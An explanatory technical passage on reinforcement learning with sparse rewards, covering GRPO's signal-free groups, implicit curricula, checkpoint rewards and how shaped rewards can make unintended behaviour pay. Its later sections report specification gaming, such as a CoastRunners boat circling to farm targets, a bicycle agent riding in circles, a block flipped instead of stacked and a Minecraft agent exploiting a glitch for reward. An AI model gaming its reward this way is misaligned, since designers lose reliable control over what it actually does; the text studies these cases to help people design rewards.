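If a model solves a problem once in a thousand attempts, 98.4% of groups of 16 answers give no signal. The model needs about 63 groups to get one group that does. That is about 1,000 answers, or 1/p, as in the lock example. By contrast, *DRIFT* (2026) calculates that at least 83% of groups give a signal when the success rate is between 20% and 80%.

How much this matters depends on the training problems. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) applied the formula to the recorded solve rates of 215,608 problems in the Big-Math collection. With eight answers per problem, 44% of groups would give the learner no direction because the problem is either too hard or too easy.

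They also prove that, when k of the G answers are correct, the size of GRPO's update is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G, the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This is 0.5 for an even split and 0.24 for one success in 16, so a lone success still has a fairly large effect. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) gives the weight on each correct answer as the square root of the ratio of wrong to correct answers, which is about 3.9 for one success in 16, even if that success was a lucky guess.

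Dividing by the standard deviation therefore favours hard problems only moderately. By Bay and Yearick's formula, with groups of 16, the average update from a problem with a 0.1% success rate is about 1/130 the size of the update from a problem with a 50% success rate. In Dr. GRPO, a variant without the division, the ratio is about 1/250. Another variant, DAPO, discards groups that produce no update and samples replacements. This fills the batch with useful groups, but the model still learns nothing from the problems it always fails.

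Several recent papers report this effect in training. *Max Out GRPO Signal* (2026) calls problems with almost no successes the "dead zone". On its hard set, a model trained with ordinary GRPO solved only about 35% of the problems when given 16 attempts at each. *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026) reports that 85% of groups had no gradient at the worst point of training. It links this to a loss of variety in the model's answers, similar to an agent that presses the same button almost every time.

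Silent groups may also explain why a run fails to learn, but confirming this requires counting them. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026), GRPO learned nothing from 30 prompts but did learn from 1,000. The paper suggests that most groups in the small set had identical rewards, perhaps because the model correctly refused a harmful request eight times out of eight. It didn't count these groups, so the explanation remains a guess.

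A reward for the final answer can also stop helping after many successes. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a model that learned to answer questions by searching, with a reward only for correct answers. Its score climbed until about step 2,000, then levelled off below the score of a smaller published system. The paper attributes this partly to a weakening gradient and partly to the model having already exploited the abilities it started with.

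In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to solve puzzles about sorting robots in a programming notation they had invented. Before training, the model did not solve the puzzles even with 128 attempts, and GRPO with a pass/fail reward made no progress. The researchers then rewarded the model for the share of test cases passed, which raised the rate of full solutions slightly above zero. When they switched back to pass/fail, the rate plateaued below 1% for about 450 steps and then rose sharply to nearly 100%.

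Each step used 48 puzzles with 16 answers each. At a success rate of 0.1%, fewer than one puzzle per step would have a successful answer on average, while at 1% about seven would. The signal can therefore grow several-fold while the curve still looks flat. Sun and colleagues describe the jump as the moment when the model discovers the key strategy. They may be right, but the lock produces the same kind of curve through gradual improvement at every choice, so the curve alone isn't enough to confirm their explanation.

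### When easier problems remove the plateau

Training sets normally contain problems of varying difficulty, and GRPO gets most of its signal from the ones the model sometimes solves. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) calls this a natural curriculum. Whether this curriculum ever reaches the hard problems depends on how the difficulties are spaced.

Suppose the agent practises on locks with 5, 10, 15 and 20 choices, and each shorter lock uses the beginning of the longest lock's sequence. Once the agent has mastered the 5-choice lock, random presses on the remaining choices open the 10-choice lock once in 32 episodes instead of once in 1,024, and each lock it masters makes the next one learnable in the same way. If the agent practises only on the 5-choice and 20-choice locks, it opens the long one only once in 32,768 episodes after mastering the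 short one.

*On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) proves a result of this kind for a small transformer, the type of neural network used in language models. The model receives a starting state and a list of L operations, and it earns a reward only if it reports the correct final state. It can already perform any single operation, but it has to learn which operation on the list to apply at each step.

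The model learns the task when trained only on short lists. When trained on lists above a critical length, it starts with a success rate close to chance and a gradient that is exponentially small in the list length L. As with the lock, supervised training on the intermediate states overcomes this problem. During mixed training, the gradient for lists of length L is approximately proportional to Δ^L(1 − Δ), where Δ is the margin by which the model scores the correct next state above an unrelated one. This has the same form as q²⁰(1 − q) in the lock.

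When training mixes lists of different lengths, the outcome depends on the ratio R between each length and the next. If R is a moderate constant, the longer lists begin to produce a useful gradient while the shorter ones still do, so the plateaus are short. If R is large, the model has nearly perfected the shorter lists before the longer ones produce any useful gradient. The shorter lists then improve the shared skill only very slowly, because 1 − Δ is close to zero. Performance stays flat for a long time, then rises quickly once the success rate on the longer lists becomes noticeable.

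Huang and colleagues first tested this on a simplified model. When trained on lists of a single length, the model learned lists of 5 operations but stayed on a plateau with lists of 15 or 45. When it trained on a mixture of all three lengths, progress carried over from each length to the next. When the mixture contained only lists of 5 and 35 operations, the success rate on the longer lists stayed near zero throughout.

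They then trained two Qwen language models with GRPO to multiply numbers of equal length. The smaller one, with 1.5 billion parameters, exceeded 90% accuracy within 100 steps when it trained only on 3-digit or only on 4-digit numbers. On 5-digit numbers alone, it scored zero for all 1,000 steps. When the training mix had closely spaced lengths, accuracy on longer multiplications rose soon after accuracy on shorter ones, and even the longest improved. With widely spaced lengths, accuracy on the next length up went through a long plateau, and accuracy on the longest stayed at zero.

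The comparison is fair for the smaller model, because the closely spaced mix (3 to 9 digits) and the widely spaced mix (3, 6 and 9 digits) had the same maximum. For the larger model, the closely spaced mix stopped at 10 digits and the widely spaced one at 18, so its hardest problems were also much harder. A flat line at zero for 1,000 steps also can't show whether the model was on a long plateau, as the theory predicts, or would never have learned.

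In the theory, problems differ only in length and all require the same skill. The authors acknowledge that hard problems in practice may need skills that the easier ones don't teach. An example would be a 5-choice lock whose sequence is unrelated to that of the 20-choice lock. A learner that mastered the shorter lock would still open the longer one only once in a million tries.

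## How much do subgoal rewards speed learning up?

Subgoal rewards speed learning up by replacing one long search with several short ones. In the lock, this cuts the number of episodes by a factor of thousands. The reductions in published experiments are usually smaller and depend heavily on where the rewards are placed.

### The checkpoint calculation

The checkpoints after choices 5, 10 and 15 divide the lock into four stretches of five choices. An agent that presses at random gets five choices right with probability 1/32, so it reaches the first checkpoint after 32 episodes on average. If it repeats those five presses from then on, each new episode effectively starts at choice 6, and the next stretch takes about another 32 episodes. The four stretches take about 4 × 32 = 128 episodes in total, compared with 1,048,576 without checkpoints. The speedup is smaller when counted in presses,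 about 1,200 instead of 2.1 million, because the agent has to repeat what it has learned in each episode before trying anything new.

This calculation assumes that one success is enough to learn a stretch and that the agent then repeats the stretch without error.

A Q-learner whose estimates start at zero needs more than one success to learn a stretch. The first bonus raises only the estimate for the fifth press. The estimate for the fourth press rises only after the agent gets four presses right by chance, which takes 16 episodes on average. Raising the estimate for the third press then takes 8 episodes, and so on. If the agent otherwise always picks the action with the highest estimate, a stretch takes 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 = 62 episodes, and all four take about 250. Learning the lock without checkpoints also takes twice as long, about 2.1 million episodes, so the ratio hardly changes.

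Errors in the learned presses reduce the gain. If the agent gets each learned press right only 95% of the time, it reaches choice 16 in 46% of episodes, and the total rises from 128 to about 196 episodes. An agent that retained nothing would need about a million episodes with or without checkpoints.

For a policy-gradient learner, the size of the bonus also matters. In an untrained agent, a bonus of b = 1 raises the gradient for each of the first five choices from 4.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 0.016, and b = 0.1 raises it to a tenth of that. The bonuses don't change the gradient for the last five choices, because no checkpoint comes after them. That gradient grows only as the agent learns the first 15 presses, and it reaches about 0.016 once the agent has learned them all.

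### Uneven and missing checkpoints

A stretch of n choices takes about 2ⁿ episodes, so the longest stretch accounts for most of the total:

| Checkpoints after choices | Longest stretch | Episodes (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 20 | 1,048,576 |
| 2, 4, 6 | 14 | 16,396 |
| 10 | 10 | 2,048 |
| 5, 10 | 10 | 1,088 |
| 5, 10, 15 | 5 | 128 |

Three checkpoints near the start speed learning up less than a single one in the middle. Leaving out any one of the three evenly spaced checkpoints makes learning more than eight times slower, because two stretches of 32 episodes become one of 1,024. But small errors in placement matter little: with the last checkpoint after choice 16 instead of 15, the total is 144 episodes. Adding more checkpoints has diminishing returns. A single checkpoint in the middle saves more than a million episodes, but going from three checkpoints to a checkpoint after every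 choice saves only about a hundred more.

A designer who leaves out a checkpoint can't count on the learner to find it. In the laser gridworld, all five algorithms failed when crossing the beams earned no reward. Molinghen and Lenaerts point out that one family of methods finds subgoals automatically by comparing successful episodes with failed ones and looking for features that the successes share. These methods can't help here because there are no successes to compare.

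The comparison between a million episodes and 128 applies to agents that explore at random. Checkpoints help a systematic explorer most when failures are otherwise uninformative. The optimistic Q-learner opens the lock by episode 21 without any checkpoints, so they would help it little. In the password version, where the agent learns nothing from the lock until the end, even a methodical search takes about 524,000 episodes. If the checkpoints give their bonuses as soon as the agent reaches them, the same search takes about 66 episodes, because it only has to try up to 32 combinations at a time.

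*Reward Design for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2025) gives bounds that separate the contributions of exploration and extra reward on a chain task with two size parameters, n₁ and n₂. With the task reward alone, the expected number of samples needed is at least 2 to the power n₁, minus 1. Adding an exploration bonus reduces this to n₁(n₁ + n₂ + 2), and adding a learned shaping reward as well reduces it to at most n₁ + n₂ + 2. If both parameters are 20, these are at least 1,048,575, exactly 840 and at most 42. The exploration bonus alone removes the exponential growth, and the shaping reward then reduces the number of samples by a further factor of at least 20.

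### How far a reward has to spread

After finding a reward, the learner still has to carry its value back to the start of the task, which is why the Q-learner above needed five successes per stretch. Zhai and colleagues analysed this process separately in *Computational Benefits of Intermediate Rewards for Goal-Reaching Policy Learning*.

They studied tasks with deterministic outcomes and a method called *synchronous value iteration*, which recalculates the value of every state at once:

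Vₖ₊₁(s) = max over a of [r + γVₖ(s′)]

Here k counts the iterations, r is the reward for the step from s to s′, and all values start at zero. Suppose only the goal gives a reward, B. After one iteration, only the states one step from the goal have a positive value. After two, the states two steps away do too. In general, a state at distance d has a value of zero until k reaches d, and γᵈ⁻¹B from then on. An agent that always moves to the neighbouring state with the highest value is therefore certain to reach the goal from the start once k equals the distance between them.

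Zhai and colleagues then add equal rewards for subgoals that the agent can visit only once per episode. If every route to the goal passes through all the subgoals in the same order, value spreads backward from all of them at once. The number of iterations needed falls from the full distance between start and goal to the longest gap between consecutive subgoals, counting the gaps from the start to the first subgoal and from the last subgoal to the goal. In their example, a 4 × 4 grid with walls and two subgoals, it falls from 8 to 3. The agent still takes the shortest path, because every route collects the same rewards in the same order and discounting makes it better to collect them sooner.

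In the lock, the number of iterations falls from 20 to 5. This fourfold speedup is small compared with the one in random search, because value iteration starts with a complete description of where every action leads and so doesn't have to search for the reward, which is where subgoals help most. The longest gap matters most in both calculations, but value iteration time grows only in proportion to the gap, while random search time in the lock grows exponentially with it.

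Few practical tasks have the single-route structure. Of the seven tasks Zhai and colleagues classify, only Montezuma's Revenge does. Pacman and three strategy games (Dota 2, StarCraft II and Honor of Kings) have one-way subgoals but several possible routes, and an ordinary maze and Go fit neither description. With several routes, subgoal rewards can still reduce the number of iterations if their sizes meet certain conditions, though the agent may no longer take the shortest path. The researchers caution that even the games they classify break other assumptions of the theory, such as deterministic outcomes and equal bonuses.

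In *Unpacking Reward Shaping*, Gupta, Zhai and Pacchiano (2022) proved that particular choices of shaped reward reduce the number of samples that learners need when they have to explore.

### Pacman, mazes and doors

Zhai and colleagues also trained agents with ordinary Q-learning. In their first experiment, Pacman has to eat all the food in a small level while a ghost takes the shortest path towards him. Winning gives a reward of 10 and getting caught gives −10. In two of the settings, each piece of food gives an additional reward of 1 or 10. Pacman can eat each piece only once, so these are one-time rewards. The win rates come from 1,000 test games per entry, with 100 games in each of ten repeated runs:

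| Training episodes | No food reward | Food reward of 1 | Food reward of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 500 | 0.1% | 33.0% | 57.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.6% | 78.0% | 93.6% |
| 1,500 | 89.5% | 92.6% | 95.7% |
| 2,000 | 93.7% | 97.8% | 97.0% |
| 2,500 | 96.0% | 98.4% | 97.9% |

The food reward of 10 seems to turn an agent that almost never wins after 500 episodes into one that usually does. After 2,000 episodes, the win rates with and without the reward differ by only about three percentage points, so the reward mostly speeds up learning. Agents with the larger food reward reached a win rate of about 94% in 1,000 episodes, while agents without a food reward took 2,000. Without a food reward, the win rate stayed below 1% for 1,000 episodes and then jumped to nearly 90%, much like the flat start and sudden rise in the lock.

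Agents given the larger of the two food rewards were clearly ahead at 500 and 1,000 episodes, but those given the smaller one were slightly ahead from 2,000 onward. With only ten runs per setting, a difference of less than one point may be noise. The choice of what to reward mattered much more than the size of the food reward, since a reward for surviving each step held learning back.

The other experiments used MiniGrid gridworlds. In a 7 × 7 maze with a single path, the goal gave a reward of 10, and in one version certain squares along the path also gave a one-time reward of 1. The researchers trained 100 separate agents for each version and tested each agent once. After 18 training episodes, 59 agents with the extra rewards reached the goal, compared with 6 without them. After 36 episodes, all 100 agents with the extra rewards and 10 without them reached it.

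A larger gridworld, 3-Door, has three routes to the goal, each blocked by locked doors whose keys the agent has to find. With subgoal rewards, the agent earned 2 for picking up a key or opening a door. After 40 episodes, 90 of 100 agents with these rewards reached the goal, compared with 3 of those with only the goal reward. After 160 episodes, 74 of the agents without subgoal rewards succeeded, so the rewards made learning at least four times faster.

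These gains are substantial but far smaller than the factor of 8,192 in the lock, probably because an agent in a maze can turn round after a wrong move, as it can in the corridor. It therefore has a reasonable chance of finding the goal without subgoal rewards. The researchers saw the same pattern with three deep reinforcement learning algorithms (DQN, PPO and a policy-gradient method called A2C), each with ten training runs per setting.

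### Diamonds in Minecraft

The video game Minecraft is a much larger example. A player starts with nothing in a randomly generated world and, to collect a diamond, has to chop wood, make tools for mining stone, use stone tools to mine iron, and make an iron pickaxe. Experienced players take about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues (2022), in *Video PreTraining (VPT)*, set their agent the even harder task of making a diamond pickaxe within ten minutes. They worked backward from the pickaxe to estimate how many of each item a player might need, and rewarded the agent for collecting items up to that number:

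| Item | Quantity rewarded | Reward for each | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logs | 8 | 1/8 | 1 |
| Planks | 20 | 1/20 | 1 |
| Sticks | 16 | 1/16 | 1 |
| Cobblestone | 11 | 1/11 | 1 |
| Crafting table, wooden pickaxe, stone pickaxe, furnace | 1 of each | 1 | 1 per type |
| Coal | 5 | 2/5 | 2 |
| Torches | 16 | 1/8 | 2 |
| Iron ore, iron ingots | 3 of each | 4/3 | 4 per type |
| Iron pickaxe | 1 | 4 | 4 |
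| Diamonds | No limit | 8/3 | No limit |
| Diamond pickaxes | No limit | 8 | No limit |

The limits prevent the agent from earning more and more reward by making planks. If each plank gave a reward of 1, a full set of 20 would be worth 20 times as much as the crafting table. Baker and colleagues divided the reward by the quantity because they worried that the agent would otherwise concentrate on planks and neglect the table. They left diamonds and diamond pickaxes unlimited so that the agent would keep going after it made its first pickaxe.

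Even with all these rewards, an agent that started from random behaviour received almost no reward and never learned to collect logs reliably, because the first reward was too many actions away. Chopping one log takes 60 attack actions in a row, even if the agent is already facing a tree. Baker and colleagues put the chance that a naive random policy does this at one in 2⁶⁰, or about one in 10¹⁸.

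They solved this problem by first training the agent to imitate human players, using about 70,000 hours of online video. With reinforcement learning, the agent then learned to obtain iron ore and furnaces, but not to smelt iron ingots. The researchers think that the pretrained agent was too unlikely to smelt iron even when it had the materials, which would be another case of a reward too hard to reach by chance. An agent with additional training on videos of early play made an iron pickaxe in more than 80% of episodes, collected diamonds in almost 20% and made a diamond pickaxe in 2.5%. Human players with the same goal did so in 57%, 15% and 12% of episodes, respectively.

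The agent also had to retain skills it had not yet had a chance to use. Baker and colleagues added a penalty for moving too far from the pretrained policy. Without the penalty, progress stalled after about 100,000 episodes, and the agent obtained only logs, planks, sticks and crafting tables. It apparently forgot how to make the later items while learning to collect the early ones.

The item rewards also had drawbacks. The fastest way to collect cobblestone is to dig straight down and leave the crafting table behind, but the agent needs the table to make a stone pickaxe. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes a VPT agent that used a glitch to collect the crafting-table reward without producing a usable table, so it could not make a wooden pickaxe either. Some of the design effort also had little effect. The researchers rewarded coal and torches because human players find them useful, but the agent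 rarely smelted with coal or placed torches.

Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2023), in *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models*, trained an agent to collect diamonds in Minecraft without any human data. *Nature* published a later version in 2025 as *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*. Their algorithm, DreamerV3, learns a model of the game and practises on sequences that the model predicts. In each episode, the agent received a reward of 1 the first time it obtained each of 12 items: five made of wood (logs, planks, sticks, a crafting table and a pickaxe), three of stone (cobblestone, a pickaxe and a furnace), three of iron (ore, ingots and a pickaxe), and the diamond. It also lost 0.01 for each heart of health it lost and gained 0.01 for each it recovered, though the researchers did not test whether this helped.

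A one-time reward depends on what has already happened in the episode, so a new log may or may not earn a reward in situations that look the same on screen. Hafner and colleagues therefore showed the agent the largest number of each item it had held so far in the episode, so that it could work out which milestones it had already reached. Because each milestone was worth 1, the return roughly equalled the number of milestones reached.

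After 100 million steps, DreamerV3 had an average return of 9.1, compared with 7.1 for IMPALA, 6.3 for Rainbow and 5.1 for PPO, three established algorithms. All ten DreamerV3 runs found at least one diamond during training, and none of the other algorithms' runs did. But even by the end, DreamerV3 collected diamonds in only 0.4% of episodes. The other algorithms got as far as advanced items such as the iron pickaxe, which suggests that going from there to a diamond was the hardest step. Baker and colleagues note that human players often take more than 10,000 actions to find a diamond after making that pickaxe.

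These results don't measure how much the milestones helped, because all four algorithms received the same rewards and the researchers report no run with a reward for diamonds alone. DreamerV3 could also reach the first milestone more easily than the VPT agent could. Hafner and colleagues simplified block breaking, because an agent that picks its actions partly at random would struggle to hold a key down for long enough. They also made crafting an item a single abstract action instead of a series of mouse movements. The milestones were within reach partly because these changes reduced the number of actions needed to get from one to the next.

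A later system, Dreamer 4, used the mouse and keyboard again and learned from recorded play without practising in the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) uses events in the VPT recordings to define 20 tasks, each with its own success-or-failure reward. During testing, a fixed sequence of prompts guided the agent through the intermediate tasks on the way to the diamond.

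## When does a subgoal reward make the wrong behaviour pay best?

Video PreTraining (VPT) limited how many planks its Minecraft agent could earn rewards for, because otherwise the agent might have earned more by making planks than by making a pickaxe. A designer can often check for this problem before training by comparing the total discounted reward for the intended behaviour with the total for the most rewarding alternative.

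The behaviour with the larger sum of rewards is the better policy under that reward, though the agent may not learn it. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) point out in *Specification gaming* that a very good learning algorithm may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker algorithm would miss. A faulty reward can therefore seem to work until someone improves the learning algorithm.

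### Loops

Suppose an agent can collect a bonus b now and again every L steps. If it does this forever, its return is

b + γᴸb + γ²ᴸb + … = b/(1 − γᴸ)

If it heads for a goal d steps away instead, and the goal gives a reward of R, its return is γᵈR. Looping pays better when

b/(1 − γᴸ) > γᵈR

With a bonus of b = 1, a loop of L = 4 steps and a discount factor of γ = 0.99, repeating the loop forever gives a discounted return of about 25.4. This is more than a goal reward of 10, even if the goal is right next to the agent. If the goal is ten steps away, any bonus above 0.36 makes looping forever better than going to the goal. The same condition determines whether one lap before leaving is better than leaving immediately, so if one lap increases the return, another lap will too.

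Even a very small bonus can be enough. Suppose the agent in the lock could step back from a checkpoint and forward again, collecting the bonus each time. With γ = 0.99 and a bonus of 0.02 at the last checkpoint, it would earn a higher discounted return by repeating this than by opening the lock for a reward of 1, even if it knew all the right presses.

Heavier discounting reduces the value of both the loop and the goal. With γ = 0.9, the four-step loop is worth only 2.9, and a goal reward of 10 beats it only if the goal is at most 11 steps away. A time limit helps more because it limits the number of laps, but an agent can still earn 50 from the loop in a 200-step episode without discounting. If the agent can observe the time remaining, it does best by looping as long as possible and reaching the goal just before time runs out.

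In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal and did not punish it for riding away. The agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. It earned reward on the part of each circle that brought it closer to the goal and lost nothing on the rest.

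Klassen (2016) illustrates the problem with a short row of states in a lecture named after the paper it covers, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). Every ordinary step gives a reward of −1, reaching the goal gives 100, and the designer adds 3 for each step in the right direction. A step forward and a step back then gain 2 − 1 = 1. Without discounting, enough repetitions outweigh any goal reward. With γ = 0.99, going back and forth forever yields only about 51, so reaching the goal is still better. If each step back also took away the 3, as in potential-based shaping, a round trip would lose 2.

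Later accounts of the bicycle experiment differ from the original. In the version that *ELLA* (2021) uses as a warning about its own method, the bicycle circles the goal.

In the lecture slides *Shaping*, Parr (2024) describes a reward for keeping balance rather than for riding towards the goal. That version is closer to the rewards for staying put discussed below.

Murphy also mentions a football agent that keeps touching the ball, which is a much shorter loop. *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation* (2024) credits the story to Ng and colleagues. In Parr's version, the agent "vibrates" against the ball. With γ = 0.99, a touch every second step is worth about 50 times the bonus for a single touch, so the reward for scoring would have to be more than 50 times the bonus to make scoring the better choice.

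OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played the boat-racing game CoastRunners. Players score points by hitting targets along the course, and the game does not directly reward progress around it. The researchers assumed that a high score would mean finishing the race, but the agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly hit three targets just as they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but on average it scored 20% more than human players.

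Krakovna and colleagues describe the targets as a shaping reward, but according to OpenAI they were the game's own scoring system, so nobody had added them to speed up learning. The inequality still applies, with R close to zero because finishing earned little or nothing. Making every target worth less would not have helped, because the score for completing the course would have shrunk in proportion.

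### Staying put

A loop can be as short as one step. If the agent receives a reward of b for every step it stays in a state, staying there forever gives a discounted return of b/(1 − γ), or 100b when γ is 0.99.

Zhai and colleagues give an example on a small grid where reaching the goal earns 10, reaching a subgoal earns 100 and γ is 0.9. The subgoal is next to a wall, and the agent earns the subgoal reward again each time it walks into the wall. Doing this forever gives a discounted return of 100/(1 − 0.9) = 1,000, so the agent never moves on to the goal, however many rounds of value iteration the designer runs. Even if the goal were one step away, the subgoal reward would have to be below 1 for leaving to give a higher return.

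The reward doesn't have to be large if the agent can collect it at every step. In the Pacman experiment described earlier, Zhai and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for each action that Pacman survived, in addition to 1 for each piece of food:

| Training episodes | Win rate, food reward only | Win rate, food and survival rewards |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 33.0% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 78.0% | 2.5% |
| 1,500 | 92.6% | 2.2% |
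| 2,000 | 97.8% | 7.7% |
| 2,500 | 98.4% | 12.9% |

Winning at Pacman ends the game, so the survival rewards stop. Without discounting, dodging the ghost for ten more steps earns as much as the reward of 10 for winning. Zhai and colleagues report that Pacman concentrated on dodging the ghost instead of eating, and eventually got caught.

If Pacman can dodge the ghost indefinitely, doing so is the best policy under this reward. But the trained agents had not learned to do it reliably, and their win rate was still rising when training stopped. Slower learning may therefore explain part of the low win rate, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of the change in the best policy.

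Parr's bicycle shows how a reward for staying safe can also discourage necessary risks. Suppose the agent earns 0.1 for each step it stays upright and γ is 0.99, so that riding safely forever is worth 10. Turning towards the goal carries a 10% chance of falling and losing that 10, an average loss of 1. If the agent earns 1 for reaching the goal, turning gains it at most 0.9 on average, so it does better to keep riding in circles.

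Penalties can keep an agent away from a state it needs to pass through. If entering the state carries a penalty c and the goal, with reward R, is m steps further on, going through is worthwhile only when γᵐR > c. Zhai and colleagues give an example with a goal reward of 10 and γ = 0.9, where the agent still goes to the goal when the penalty is 1 but stays away when it is 10. The lock with a penalty of −1 per press has a similar problem.

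### Detours

Paying each bonus only once per episode prevents loops, but the agent may still go out of its way to collect it. Suppose the direct route to the goal takes D steps, and a route that is m steps longer passes a bonus at step j. The longer route pays better when

γʲb + γᴰ⁺ᵐR > γᴰR, which gives b > γᴰ⁻ʲ(1 − γᵐ)R

Suppose an agent can reach a goal worth 10 by a direct route of 20 steps or by a detour of 30 steps that collects a subgoal bonus at step 10. With γ = 0.99, the detour gives a higher discounted return if the bonus is above about 0.865. A bonus of 1, a tenth of the goal reward, is therefore enough to make the agent take 50% longer to reach the goal.

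The threshold doesn't simply rise or fall with the discount factor:

| γ | Smallest bonus that makes the detour pay |
|---|---|
| 1 | Any positive bonus |
| 0.99 | 0.86 |
| 0.95 | 2.40 |
| 0.9 | 2.27 |
| 0.8 | 0.96 |

The ten extra steps don't reduce the agent's return if rewards are not discounted. Under heavy discounting, a goal 20 steps away adds so little to the return that a small bonus after ten steps can outweigh the loss from the delay.

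Zhai and colleagues derive a general condition for tasks with one-way subgoals and several routes. Let h be the shortest distance from one subgoal to another or from a subgoal to the goal. If the goal and a subgoal are equally far away, visiting the subgoal first earns b and delays the goal by at least h steps. Going straight to the goal is then better when

R/b > 1/(1 − γʰ)

With γ = 0.99 and h = 5, the theorem guarantees the shortest path even when the goal is somewhat further away than the nearest subgoal, provided the goal reward is more than about 20 times the subgoal reward. Below that ratio, the guarantee holds only when the goal is sufficiently closer than the subgoal. In the example where the subgoal is 20 steps from the goal, the theorem gives the same threshold of 0.865.

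The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so an agent may take the shortest path even when it fails.

To test the trade-off, Zhai and colleagues used a gridworld called 4-Door, with three routes to the goal. The shortest takes 12 steps and has the fewest locked doors. The longest has at least three. Picking up a key or opening a door earned 2, and reaching the goal earned either 10 or 1,000. They trained 100 Q-learning agents for each setting with γ = 0.9 and measured the average number of steps:

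| Training episodes | Steps, goal reward of 10 | Steps, goal reward of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 24.7 | 22.5 |
| 350 | 22.7 | 20.9 |
| 750 | 22.9 | 19.4 |
| 1,550 | 23.4 | 13.0 |
| 3,150 | 24.0 | 12.2 |

By 150 episodes, nearly all the agents reached the goal in both settings. With the smaller goal reward, they settled on a 24-step route and collected 12 in subgoal rewards. More training made this route slightly longer, because the agents were getting better at maximising their reward. With the larger goal reward, they learned to take the shortest route, but this took at least ten times as many episodes as learning to reach the goal reliably.

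Discounting explains the difference. The extra keys and doors on the long route add about 8 in reward before discounting, but the agent reaches the goal 12 steps later. That delay reduces the discounted goal reward by about 2 when the goal reward is 10 and by more than 200 when it is 1,000. DQN, A2C and PPO also took longer successful routes with a goal reward of 10 and the shortest route with 1,000.

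A detour may be acceptable if the designer only cares whether the agent reaches the goal, but not if the task is a race.

### When are one-time rewards harmless?

As with value iteration earlier, the shortest path remains the best one under one-time rewards when every route to the goal passes through all the subgoals in the same order. The checkpoints in the lock meet this condition, but doors on alternative routes don't.

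Zhai and colleagues prove this only for deterministic tasks, and it can fail when outcomes are random. Suppose a robot must pass a checkpoint to reach its goal. If it uses most of its battery early, it reaches the checkpoint 90% of the time but the goal only 45% of the time. If it saves the battery, it reaches the checkpoint 60% of the time and then always reaches the goal. With a task reward of 1 and no discounting, saving the battery gives the higher expected reward. A checkpoint bonus above 0.5 makes using the battery early give the higher expected reward, even though every successful attempt passes the checkpoint and collects the bonus once.

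The condition also applies to what the program detects, which may differ from what the designer intended. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot arm that was supposed to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The designers rewarded the height of the red block's bottom face when the arm wasn't touching the block. Stacking raises that face, but the agent raised it by turning the block upside down. Giving the reward only once would not have fixed this, because a single flip was enough to get it.

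Smaller bonuses reduce the risk of the agent doing better by failing. If it can collect at most n bonuses of size b in an episode, and a successful agent needs D steps, success pays better than any failure as long as

nb < γᴰR

With R = 10, D = 20 and γ = 0.99, each bonus can be as large as 2.0 if there are four bonuses, but only 0.04 if the agent can collect one on each of 200 steps. *ELLA*, a method that rewards an agent for completing simple instructions on the way to a harder one, uses a limit of this kind. The designer can set a larger bonus if they know how long the task takes or how many subtasks it contains. If the bonus is still too small to learn from, they can multiply the bonus and the task reward by the same constant. The limit alone doesn't rule out detours, since a bonus of 2 is more than enough to cause the detour described above.

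Zhai and colleagues especially recommend keeping repeatable rewards small, and point to the rewards OpenAI used for the strategy game Dota 2. Winning earned 5, and one-time achievements such as destroying a tower or barracks earned between 2.25 and 6. Repeatable rewards were much smaller, at 0.006 per unit of gold and 0.002 per unit of experience. But gaining about 830 units of gold earns as much reward as winning, so a designer can tell little from the size of a single reward without knowing how many times the agent can earn it in a game.

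One-time rewards also require the agent to have a record of what it has already collected, as DreamerV3 did in Minecraft. A Q-learner that saw only its position would average the visits that earn a bonus with those that don't. In the lock, position alone is enough, because the agent can't pass the second checkpoint without having passed the first.

Klassen describes a gridworld where an agent has to pick up numbered flags in order, and the state includes how many it has so far. With ten subgoals in a fixed order, this count has 11 possible values. If the agent can complete them in any order, the state must record which ones are complete. That gives 1,024 combinations, and a learner with a separate estimate for each combination has far more to learn.

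*R2D-RL* (2026), a simulated football environment, divides the pitch into a 32 × 50 grid and assigns each cell the estimated value of an attack with the ball there. The team earns a shaping reward only when the ball reaches a cell with a higher value than any it has reached before, and the reward equals the increase. Passing the ball back and forth over the same ground therefore earns no further shaping reward. In the experiments, losing the ball brought no penalty, so a team could still gain shaping reward from a risky forward pass that ended its attack.

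### How experts choose reward weights

These sums are easy to work out in a small example, but experts often don't do it. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people with reinforcement learning experience, mostly PhD students, to train an agent for a simple gridworld task. Each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings.

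The Hungry Thirsty task lasts 200 steps. Food is in one corner of the grid and water is in another. The agent's goal is to avoid being hungry for as many steps as possible, which requires eating at every step. It can't eat while thirsty, and at each step it has a 10% chance of becoming thirsty. The participants chose four rewards, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

Participants could have used the exact task reward, which was 1 for every step without hunger and 0 otherwise. All the available algorithms could learn from it, so shaping was unnecessary, but 97% of participants shaped the reward anyway. Booth and colleagues then used value iteration to check whether the best policy under each submitted reward performed as well as the best policy under the task reward. For 53% of participants, it performed worse in at least one layout of the grid.

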